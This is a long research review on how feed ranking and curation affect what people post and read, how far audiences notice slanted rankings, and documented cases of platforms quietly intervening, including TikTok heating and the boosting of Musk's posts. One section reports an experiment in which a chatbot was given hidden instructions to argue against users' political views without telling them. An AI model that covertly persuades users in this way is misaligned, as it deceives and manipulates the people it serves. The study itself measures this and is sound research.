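Even if being picked makes commenters write a little better, the discussion as a whole may not improve. *The Impact of Featuring Comments in Online Discussions* (Waterschoot, van den Hemel and van den Bosch, 2024) compared 143 discussions on the Dutch news site NU.nl in which moderators had featured comments with 66 in which they had not. The study split each discussion at the moment moderators featured the first comment or, if they featured none, at the typical time for doing so, 123 minutes after publication.

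| Measure of quality | Featured comments: before → after | None featured: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that users flagged | 9.7% → 9.7% | 9.1% → 10.1% |
| Comments that moderators rejected | 23.5% → 20.9% | 23.3% → 22.2% |
| Average likes per comment | 5.7 → 3.4 | 5.7 → 3.6 |
| Comments good enough to feature, as judged by software | 14.4% → 8.3% | 14.0% → 8.9% |

None of the differences between the two groups after the split was statistically significant, which suggests that few people modelled their own comments on the featured ones.

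The discussions with featured comments lasted longer, gaining an average of 207 comments after the split, compared with 126 in the others. But the moderators did not choose discussions at random. They may have featured comments where they expected the debate to continue, and they had less chance to feature anything in discussions that ended early. The two groups looked alike before the split, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Waterschoot and colleagues recommend a randomised test.

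The Dutch result is compatible with the Facebook one. Facebook changed the whole top of the discussion, while NU.nl's moderators featured about nine comments out of 600. They had already rejected more than a fifth of all comments, so there was less room for improvement. And 209 discussions are too few to reveal a small effect.

### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook covertly altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would change what they posted. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software withheld some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word from one group of users, and some that contained a negative word from another. Each user's chance of having any such post withheld was fixed at between 10% and 90%. Control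 groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

| Posts withheld | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

The effects on emotional words are real but tiny. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one word in 1,000. The people who posted that week wrote about 200 words each on average, so at that rate someone would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. Kramer and colleagues anticipated this concern, arguing that small effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

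Their measure is also crude. The software counts words from a list, so it scores "not happy" as positive and misses sarcasm. Such errors are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. More seriously, Kramer and colleagues claimed to show that emotions spread, but they measured only words. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may withhold good news out of tact, without feeling any worse. This matters less for the effect of curation on writing, because the words changed whatever the users felt.

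*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook updates and of updates by their friends in other cities where it was not raining.

The experiment caused a public outcry, mainly because nobody had asked the users. Kramer and colleagues wrote that people had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked or studied, decided that its rules on human subjects did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow those rules, but was concerned that the methods "were not fully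 consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". For *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) studied Twitter users without manipulating what they saw, citing such ethical concerns.

### Politicians and publishers after Facebook's 2018 change

Parties and publishers need an audience, so they have more reason than most users to write what a platform rewards. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update of January 2018 favoured posts likely to attract comments, reshares and reactions such as laughter and anger, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024). *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three major ranking changes between 2016 and 2021 and found that the 2018 update changed the make-up of users' feeds the most.

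Internal Facebook documents suggest that some organisations adapted to its ranking algorithm. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that European parties had told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. One party estimated that the negative share of its messages had risen from 50% to 80%, according to CGTN (2021), citing the Journal. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

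These are the organisations' own accounts, and a party that attacks its opponents has a motive for blaming an algorithm. Independent evidence supports part of what they say. An analysis of Polish parties for The Washington Post, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), found that a mix of positive and negative messages did well before 2018, but that negative ones became more likely to get many shares afterwards. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which engagement with local Republican pages rose on Facebook in 2018 but not on Twitter. These results suggest that Facebook had begun to reward different posts, but they don't show that the parties wrote differently.

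In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) came closer to measuring whether publishers adapt to ranking changes. They studied German newspapers after two Facebook updates, in December 2013 and August 2014, designed to promote good journalism. They used each newspaper's print edition as a benchmark, since it covers the same events but doesn't depend on Facebook's ranking. The political viewpoints in each newspaper's posts became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation. So publishers do seem to adapt, and a platform can encourage them to offer more varied viewpoints.

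People can adapt to a ranking without understanding it. Chan and colleagues cite research on YouTube creators who changed their videos to suit an algorithm whose workings they could only guess at. A false rumour about what the algorithm rewards could change what creators make, at least until they noticed acting on it wasn't working.

### Writers who get no attention

There is less evidence that curation leads people to stop commenting. In the New York Times collection, 55% of commenters wrote only once, but many may have had only one thing to say. Wang and Diakopoulos cite studies in which newcomers to online communities were more likely to post again if someone had responded to them. This is again a correlation, because people who enjoy posting may write better first posts, which attract replies, and might have posted again anyway.

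In the contagion experiment, people wrote 3.3% less when Facebook withheld some of their friends' positive posts. This change was much larger than the change in emotional words, and Kramer and colleagues called it a "withdrawal effect". However, the experiment reduced what these users could read without reducing the audience for their own posts.

Professional publishers kept posting even when their audience shrank. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations over a period that included Meta's demotion of news and politics. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of restaurants and sports leagues, rose. The news organisations posted at least as often as before.

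Another post takes a newsroom little effort, and it pays someone to write it, but an amateur who lost three quarters of their audience might well give up. Talaga and colleagues also counted posts without analysing their content, so the newsrooms may have changed their style or subjects undetected.

### Clementson's supply argument

In a November 2026 commentary, Clementson describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking gives some messages more attention than others. People learn which messages spread and write more like them, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone.

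This would help explain how field experiments can find little or no effect on attitudes, even on a platform that damages public debate. The experiments compare people with different feeds, but all of those feeds draw on the same supply of posts.

Suppose 40% of the posts on a platform are angry, but its ranking favours angry posts, so they make up 60% of a typical feed. These figures are invented.

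| | Angry posts among those written | Angry posts in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the ranked feed | 40% | 60% |
| One user switches to newest first | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone switches, and writers adapt | 20% | 20% |

When one user turns off ranking, writers lose almost none of their audience and have no reason to change what they post. The same is true if researchers turn it off for 1,000 users, who are only 0.1% of the total. In the experiment, ranking raises the share of angry posts in a feed by 20 percentage points. If the platform turned ranking off for everyone, angry posts would lose their advantage, and some writers would calm down or leave. The full effect of ranking would then be 40 points, twice what the experiment measured.

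Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds to about 5,000 people on X, so their experiment could not measure how a ranking method changes the pool of posts it draws on. Berry and Taylor deliberately accepted the same limit. They distinguished how well a ranking method orders existing comments from how well it generates a good pool of comments, and called the second an "inventory effect". They then randomised the order separately for each viewer and post, so that both ranking methods drew on similar pools. Their results still imply that inventory effects exist, because people who saw better comments wrote better ones, which then joined the pool for later readers.

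*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) treats creators as players in a game who compete for a limited amount of attention. Each makes whatever will get the most exposure, given what the others are making, until nobody can gain by changing alone. In this model, an algorithm that often departs from its best guess about what users want encourages creators to make things with broad appeal, while one that follows its guesses closely encourages them to specialise. The algorithm's design can therefore change what people make without favouring any subject or opinion.

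Clementson argues for the effect but doesn't measure it, and its size is unknown. In the example, the fall in the share of angry posts to 20% is only an assumption. People may write angry posts because they are angry, and their friends may like and repost them under any ranking. The share would then stay at 40%, and the experiment with 1,000 users would have measured the whole effect.

### Testing the supply argument

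A convincing test of whether ranking changes what people write would change the ranking for everyone who reads one group of writers and leave it unchanged for readers of similar writers. Reddit's communities are fairly separate, so the company could randomly assign a new ranking to some of them for several months. Researchers would then analyse all the posts there, not just those that reached the top. They could also follow individual authors to tell whether people had changed their style or different people were posting. Switching the ranking every other week would not work, because writers need time to notice which posts the new ranking promotes.

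A government could create a similar test by accident. Australia is moving towards making chronological feeds the default, and Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that other countries may treat this as a trial. Australian politicians write mostly for Australians, so researchers could compare their posts before and after the change with those of New Zealand politicians over the same period. If, after a year or so, most Australians had kept the new default but their politicians' posts had changed no more than the New Zealanders' had, Clementson's argument would look much weaker. Australian musicians would be a poor test because many of their listeners live in countries where feeds would still be ranked.

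## Whether audiences notice

A reader who finds a forum angrier than it was last year can't easily tell whether people have become angrier or the site has changed how it ranks comments. The argument's fourth premise, that people do not notice curation, covers several things, and someone may notice one and miss the rest. For example, a reader might see that four comments in favour of street cameras sit at the top of a discussion but not realise that an editor or an algorithm put them there.

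| What a reader might notice | In this discussion |
|---|---|
| Someone or something selects comments | The four comments carry a "pinned" label |
| Order affects the reader's own choices | The reader replies to the second comment partly because it is near the top |
| The order leans one way | All four pinned comments support the cameras, though half of the discussion opposes them |
| The order has changed | Until last month, the site pinned comments from both sides |

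Readers can see from the label that someone selected the comment, but not why. The unpinned comments are still on the page, but readers can't tell whether the moderator decided against pinning a particular one or never read it. Readers of The New York Times face much the same problem because the paper keeps its moderation guidelines confidential.

### Awareness that software selects posts

In 2015, Eslami and colleagues found that more than half of the 40 Facebook users they studied did not know that software curated their News Feed, according to *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025). The 2015 paper's title quotes a participant who had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close" to someone, apparently because that person's posts seldom appeared.

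That finding is now mainly of historical interest. It came from forty people, too few for a reliable percentage (even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 points), and journalists have since written a lot about Facebook's ranking. A quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had already turned off X's ranked feed, so they presumably knew they had a choice.

People can also know that software makes recommendations without knowing how to influence them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to affect their recommendations, though they may well have known that YouTube chose videos for them.

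The premise that audiences don't notice therefore looks wrong for labelled pins and probably out of date for the largest feeds. However, neither study measured how many people now know that software ranks what they see.

### Ten posts in rotated order

People who know that software ranks a feed may still believe that the order has no effect on them. Chan and colleagues, who audited Reddit's r/popular feed, tested this in August 2025 with 585 American Reddit users. They had saved the feed's top ten posts at five times in July. For each set, they made screenshots that rotated the order, so that every post appeared in every position and mostly kept the same neighbours. Only some participants could see how many upvotes and comments each post had.

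Each participant looked at three sets of ten posts and had two minutes per set to choose one to three posts they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the ten posts on personal relevance, quality, and whether the post seemed exaggerated or misleading. At the end, they said how they had made their choices.

Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. In the raw totals, about 36% of viewers chose the top post, while about 23% chose an average post in the lower half, roughly a third fewer. Showing upvotes and comment counts made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly all the posts were already very popular.

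When asked how they had decided, 94% of participants named a post's content and 30% named the community it came from. Only 27 people (4.6%) named the post's position.

The participants may have been right about most of their choices. If position had made no difference, each of the ten places would have received about a tenth of the 4,733 selections. Only about 7% of the selections would have to move to make the totals equal, so content probably did decide most of them. But the average participant made eight selections, so position must have swayed at least one choice for far more than 4.6% of people, unless a small group chose almost entirely by position.

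The limit of three choices may explain part of the effect. Participants chose 2.7 posts per set on average, so most used all three. Someone who works down the list and picks the first three appealing posts may never seriously consider the last one. They can truthfully say they chose each post for its content, even though position determined which posts they considered. The same could be true of a reader who stops after the first ten comments in a discussion.

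A post's position had no detectable effect on how relevant, good or misleading it seemed. This result is less certain than the one on selection, because participants rated each post in a separate window that hid the rest of the feed. The experiment also covered only the top ten places, and a larger gap, such as between first and fiftieth, might affect people's judgements. If the result holds, it helps explain why people miss the influence of order. A top post can gain readers without seeming better than the others, so it may not arouse suspicion.

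### Spotting a one-sided ranking

The best-known experiments on whether people notice slanted rankings concern search results. The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson published them in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and answered again. The American experiments used Australia's 2010 election because few Americans knew the candidates. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring Julia Gillard first and those favouring Tony Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither.

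In some experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant by swapping one result near the top with its counterpart near the bottom. Five of the six results on the first page then favoured one candidate, and the sixth favoured the other.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in supporters of the favoured candidate | Showed no awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
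| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| Online across the US, third result swapped | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

The increases sound larger than they are because they measure growth in the number of supporters. In the online American experiment, 1,400 people saw a slanted ranking, and the number who preferred the favoured candidate rose from 701 before searching to 961 afterwards. That is 37.1% more supporters, but the share of participants who supported the candidate rose by 18.6 percentage points. In India, where the participants were undecided voters who knew the candidates well, that share rose by only 3.6 points.

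The awareness figures need even more care. Epstein and Robertson asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them and invited them to explain. They didn't ask directly about bias, since the question might have suggested the idea. Participants counted as aware only if they answered yes and wrote something that indicated bias. Those who noticed the bias but didn't mind it, or didn't want to write an explanation, counted as unaware.

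Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* that this method gives only a lower bound on awareness. Their results suggest that the true figure can be much higher. They repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using Britain's 2015 election. A third of the participants saw a banner warning them if the ranking favoured one candidate, and another third saw both the banner and a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured.

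| Warning shown | Counted as aware | Increase in supporters among the aware | Increase among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and marks | 23.4% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people shown a warning counted as aware of the bias. The warnings evidently influenced many of the others too, because the increase in supporters among people who did not count as aware fell from 36.8% to 13.3%. The figures of 75% to 100% in the earlier experiments therefore show how many people did not complain about bias unprompted, and some of those people may have noticed it.

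Among people who received no warning, those who noticed the slant in the search rankings moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who apparently did not. The 2015 online experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a slant as evidence of the candidate's merit. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the slant, and attentive readers may both spot it more easily and absorb more of what they read.

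People notice an undisguised slant more often on some subjects than on others. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three experiments using 2016 data from Americans who said they had no strong opinions on the subject. The share who noticed bias was 28.6% for results about whether people are born gay, 38.2% for artificial intelligence and 50.3% for fracking. Opinions also shifted most on fracking and least on sexual orientation. Three subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but noticing the bias did not protect these participants as a group.

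An editor could disguise slanted pins in the same way as a slanted search page, by including one from the opposing side. In the evenly divided discussion of street cameras, four supportive pins raised the number in favour among a visitor's first ten comments from five to about seven. If one of the four opposed the cameras instead, the number would be about six. The disguise halves the effect, but the top of the discussion includes both sides.

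People can also misjudge which way a real feed is slanted, as Democrats on average did in the study of values on X.

### From an imitation search engine to a real election

Researchers have repeated the basic result several times. The number of supporters rose by 44.1% in the ordinary search condition of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* and by 51.5% in an experiment on the order of YouTube videos, reported in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*. These studies belong to the same research programme as the original, and the programme had reached its 13th study by the time of *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*. The repeated results make it hard to dismiss the first as luck, but one could still object that the method exaggerates the effect.

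Other researchers have questioned how rankings affect opinions. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues studied people with mild opinions on five debated topics. Their results suggest that participants may have adopted the view held by most of the pages they examined, and that a high position may not make a page more persuasive in itself. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the slant of a ranking helped predict changes of opinion only when participants clicked through to the articles. Both findings fit the Reddit experiment, in which order changed what people chose to read but not what they thought of it.

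Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn by multiplying three numbers: the share of voters with internet access, the share of those voters who are undecided, and the increase in supporters that the ranking produces. With 80% online, 10% of them undecided and an increase of 25%,

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02

or a margin of 2%. With the 10.6% they found in India, the result would be about 0.8% at most. The formula also assumes that every undecided voter with internet access uses the slanted search engine to decide. If only one in five did (an invented figure), the margin in the first example would fall to 0.4%.

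Ramesh Srinivasan, a UCLA professor, thinks Epstein may exaggerate how many undecided voters use Google this way, according to Government Technology. Real voters also hear from friends, television and the candidates. In the experiments, people made one search and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether the new preference would last until polling day.

None of these experiments shows that Google's results favour anyone. For that claim, Epstein relies on separate recordings of what people saw when they searched. When Donald Trump repeated a claim that Google had manipulated millions of votes, PolitiFact asked Nicholas Diakopoulos how researchers could have derived that number from 25 days of search results for 95 people. He replied that their paper did not give enough information to judge the estimate. Google dismisses Epstein's research as the work of a misguided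 amateur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). The company has an interest in the matter, and the experiments are stronger than that description implies.

### Detecting a change in the feed

To notice that a ranking has changed, a person has to remember what the feed was like before and distinguish the change from ordinary variation. Suppose someone sees 50 posts a day, and 10% of them are hostile political posts. The 23% increase that Piccardi and colleagues produced on X would add about one such post a day, raising the weekly total from 35 to 43. But random variation alone would often move the weekly total by five or six, so even someone who counted every post could not be confident that the ranking had changed.

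In the most direct evidence from the field experiments, about three quarters of Piccardi and colleagues' participants reported noticing no impact, though a sizeable minority thought they had noticed something. The participants had installed a browser extension for a study of their feeds, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary users.

Stray and colleagues describe the participants in their six-month experiment as "blinded", which normally means that people do not know which group they are in, though they could still notice changes. Participants' slightly worse experiences suggest that the changes were perceptible to some extent, but someone may find a feed a little less pleasant without suspecting that anyone has reordered it. Their behaviour hardly changed, with active use falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X.

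Participants in the 2023 experiment on X knew which feed they were using, so the experiment can't show whether people would miss a switch between feeds. It does show that people can respond to a switch they know about, though those who turned the ranked feed on may not have known that it favoured conservative posts.

People protested against Facebook's emotional contagion experiment only after the researchers published their results. The lack of earlier protest is weak evidence that nobody noticed, because a user who noticed fewer cheerful posts that week in January could easily have attributed the change to the time of year.

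### Hidden and open persuasion

People who worry about unnoticed curation often assume that audiences have no defence against influence they cannot see. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden and open persuasion by chatbot in the same sample. They gave a custom-built chatbot to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided participants into three groups for the next eight weeks.

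One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

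| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect on the yes-or-no question is too small to distinguish from zero, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On the full set of questions, it is barely statistically significant.

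The two treatments differed in more than concealment. The chatbot with the hidden arguments raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people who encountered the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, only about a fifth of the open conversation's. But a passing remark in August is bound to affect a survey in late September less than a full argument made a few minutes before the survey.

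A smaller test in the same study suggests that the amount of persuasion matters more than whether it is hidden. During the four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media more favourably to some participants and to give others a balanced account. Instructions that participants could not see were much more effective when people discussed the subject at length. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

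Users also partly noticed the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. On a five-point scale, they rated their chatbot about 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than users of the unmodified chatbot did, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation aroused far more suspicion, scoring 1.55 standard deviations above the unrelated chat on the question about persuasion, but it was also far more persuasive, so people can evidently be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt.

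The experiment is therefore good evidence that hidden influence is not necessarily strong, but it is weaker evidence about feeds. A chatbot can mention basic income only when a suitable conversation comes up, whereas a ranking applies every time someone opens the app, so a platform could expose people to a hidden slant much more often. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting more influence from its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and that either would be easier to detect. A platform that slants its feed faces the same trade-off, but its users may be slower to notice, because the posts come from many different people and a run of them on one side can look like what everyone is talking about that day.

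## Documented cases of undisclosed intervention by platforms

An undisclosed intervention happens when a platform's staff change what users see for chosen posts, people or subjects without telling the users. Experiments show that a platform could change rankings without most users noticing. Evidence of actual interventions comes from leaks, official inquiries and outside audits.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

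In 2016 Facebook showed users a list of popular news subjects called Trending Topics, and human reviewers decided which subjects to accept. On 9 May the technology site Gizmodo reported that anonymous former workers accused the company of keeping conservative news off the list. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook the next day. According to DW's *Facebook denies anti-conservative bias* (2016), he was partly concerned that Facebook might be presenting the list as the work of a "neutral, objective algorithm" while people shaped it.

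Facebook published its 28-page guidelines for reviewers two days later, according to eWeek's *Facebook to Thune*, and investigated itself. As Fortune (2016) reported, the company said that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates, and that it could not substantiate the accusations. But it made two concessions, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions*. Before July 2015, its guidance may have kept out some popular topics because major news organisations had not covered them. The company also could not rule out that "a specific reviewer took isolated actions with an improper motive".

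Similar approval rates are good evidence against a general policy of suppression but weak evidence against bias by one person. If reviewers normally approve half of conservative topics, one reviewer who handles 5% of those topics and rejects every one lowers the overall approval rate only to 47.5%.

Nobody disputes that people shaped the list, but the claim that they suppressed conservative news remains unproven. No one seems to have measured whether leaving a topic off the list reduced discussion of it.

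### TikTok's heating button

In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could promote videos by hand, which they called heating. Forbes relied on internal documents and six current and former employees, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*. An employee entered a target number of views, and the system kept putting the video into people's "For You" feeds until it reached the target. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* reported that staff often used heating to court influencers and brands.

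Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral* reports that TikTok confirmed the practice, called heating, and said it served to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators". The internal documents put heated videos at 1% to 2% of the videos people saw each day, but eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023) reports that a TikTok spokesperson put them at about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds. The spokesperson also said that only a few people in the United States could approve heated videos for American users.

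For someone who watches 200 videos a day, the first figure would mean two to four heated videos daily, and the second would mean one about every 250 days. However, both could be right if the documents counted views and TikTok counted separate videos. In that case, a heated video had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one:

1% ÷ 0.002% = 500

2% ÷ 0.002% = 1,000

Courting brands is a commercial purpose, but the same button could also promote a video about a public issue such as street cameras. As with Trending Topics, nobody seems to have measured how heating affected what people discussed.

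### The boosting of Elon Musk's posts

During the Super Bowl in February 2023, President Biden and Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's got about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to the company that night and threatened to fire the remaining engineers. About 80 people worked on the problem.

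By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, Twitter's engineers had written code that multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. The code also exempted him from the rule that stops one author from filling the screen. By comparison, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by two or four. With a factor of 1,000, the prediction of what users want has almost no effect on how Musk's posts rank, since a post that scored 0.1 would rise to 100, well above a rival with a score of 30.

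Users noticed almost at once, because many, including some who didn't follow Musk, found a dozen or more of his posts and replies in their feeds. But they had no way to know the cause. Musk joked about the flood of posts and promised "adjustments", and Platformer reported that the multiplier stayed in place at a lower level.

Musk later denied the story. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him calling the article "bogus" and saying that six months of likes and views showed no unusual boost. Musk blamed a brief bug that had given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The reporters stood by their story.

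A bug could explain some of the surge in Musk's posts, since he had nearly 129 million followers. It doesn't easily explain why one person's posts stood out so much, and Platformer's account is more detailed. But outsiders could not inspect the code that ran that week, so the reported boost by a factor of 1,000 rests on Platformer's sources. Impressions are also a poor measure of influence on discussion, since people may scroll past a post or talk only about how often they see its author.

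### A break in engagement in mid-2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. The Australian researchers Graham and Andrejevic later compared engagement with Musk's account to that of other prominent accounts, and Republican-leaning accounts to Democratic-leaning ones. According to their abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, engagement shifted around mid-July for all the accounts they examined. The researchers suggest that X had changed something across the platform. Tech Policy Press calls the findings preliminary and says they point to a possible bias in favour of Musk and some Republican-leaning accounts.

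Their method identifies a structural break, the date on which a series of numbers most clearly changes its level or trend. If an account averages 10,000 reposts a day until 12 July and 20,000 afterwards, the method will detect the same break whether the ranking showed the posts to twice as many people or twice as many people wanted to repost them.

The assassination attempt, the Republican convention that opened two days later, and Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July all gave people reason to pay more attention that week. Musk's endorsement would also attract attention to his account. These events could have helped Republican accounts more than Democratic ones at first, so a gap between the parties is not enough to show that the algorithm changed. The heise online headline *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

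Engagement with the same politicians on another platform would be a useful comparison. News would be the more likely cause if engagement rose just as much there, while a rise only on X would make a change in ranking more plausible, though the two platforms' users might also have reacted differently.

### TikTok under new owners

On 22 January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle, the company of Trump ally Larry Ellison, took control of TikTok's American business. Within days, users said TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti, whom federal officers had shot dead in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre. The Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports that the fault temporarily showed some creators zero views on videos that people had watched.

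In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, eight academics tracked public videos containing political keywords such as "ICE", "Trump" and "Epstein", and the non-political keywords "recipe" and "Oscar". Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, and those about the raids and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Views also fell, then began to recover. Because a censor would have had no reason to block recipes, an outage explains this pattern much better than political censorship.

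The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos but excluded private messages and could have missed the demotion of a small number of posts, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). According to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*, the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had confirmed cases of TikTok suppressing criticism of Trump, and it tested a private message itself. TikTok said its algorithm had not changed. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that "we can't verify it".

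Slower suppression might show up as a lasting difference between two sides. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts in April 2026. They compared pro-Trump accounts with anti-Trump ones, and accounts supporting Israel with those supporting the Palestinians. Opposing accounts had about the same reach relative to follower count. In a random pair, the pro-Trump account did better than the anti-Trump one about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

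Ibrahim and Girmay say this result shows no evidence of moderate or large suppression, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 75%, so either side could still be at a fairly serious disadvantage. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos also drew more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think the audiences for these videos were simply keener, but if TikTok rewards engagement, one might expect the videos to reach more people, so equal reach could still reflect some suppression. The study also can't show what the new owners changed, because it began more than two months after they took over.

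### Other disputes of 2025 and 2026

An audit from before the sale did find a political tilt on TikTok. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), researchers trained automated accounts on Republican or Democratic videos. The accounts watched 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. The Republican accounts received 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did, and differences in the videos' popularity did not explain the gap. *Nature* published the study in 2026. The results are good evidence of what TikTok recommended to those accounts, but they don't show that anybody at the company had decided to help Republicans.

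In another case, a sealed document obtained by Bloomberg provides direct evidence of a platform's decision. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reports that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that senators questioned the company about the experiment, and that the users who did not get the change reportedly included a teenager who died by suicide. That does not show that the change would have prevented the death. Platforms commonly withhold a change from some users to measure its effect, as Twitter did when it introduced its ranked feed, but TikTok delayed a change it had designed to protect people.

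The most serious official case against X is in France. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, traces it to two complaints in January 2025. In one, the member of parliament Éric Bothorel alleged that X had reduced the diversity of voices and that Musk had personally intervened. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that July. X called it politically motivated, denied manipulating its algorithm and refused the authorities' demands, which included access to the recommendation algorithm and real-time data on posts.

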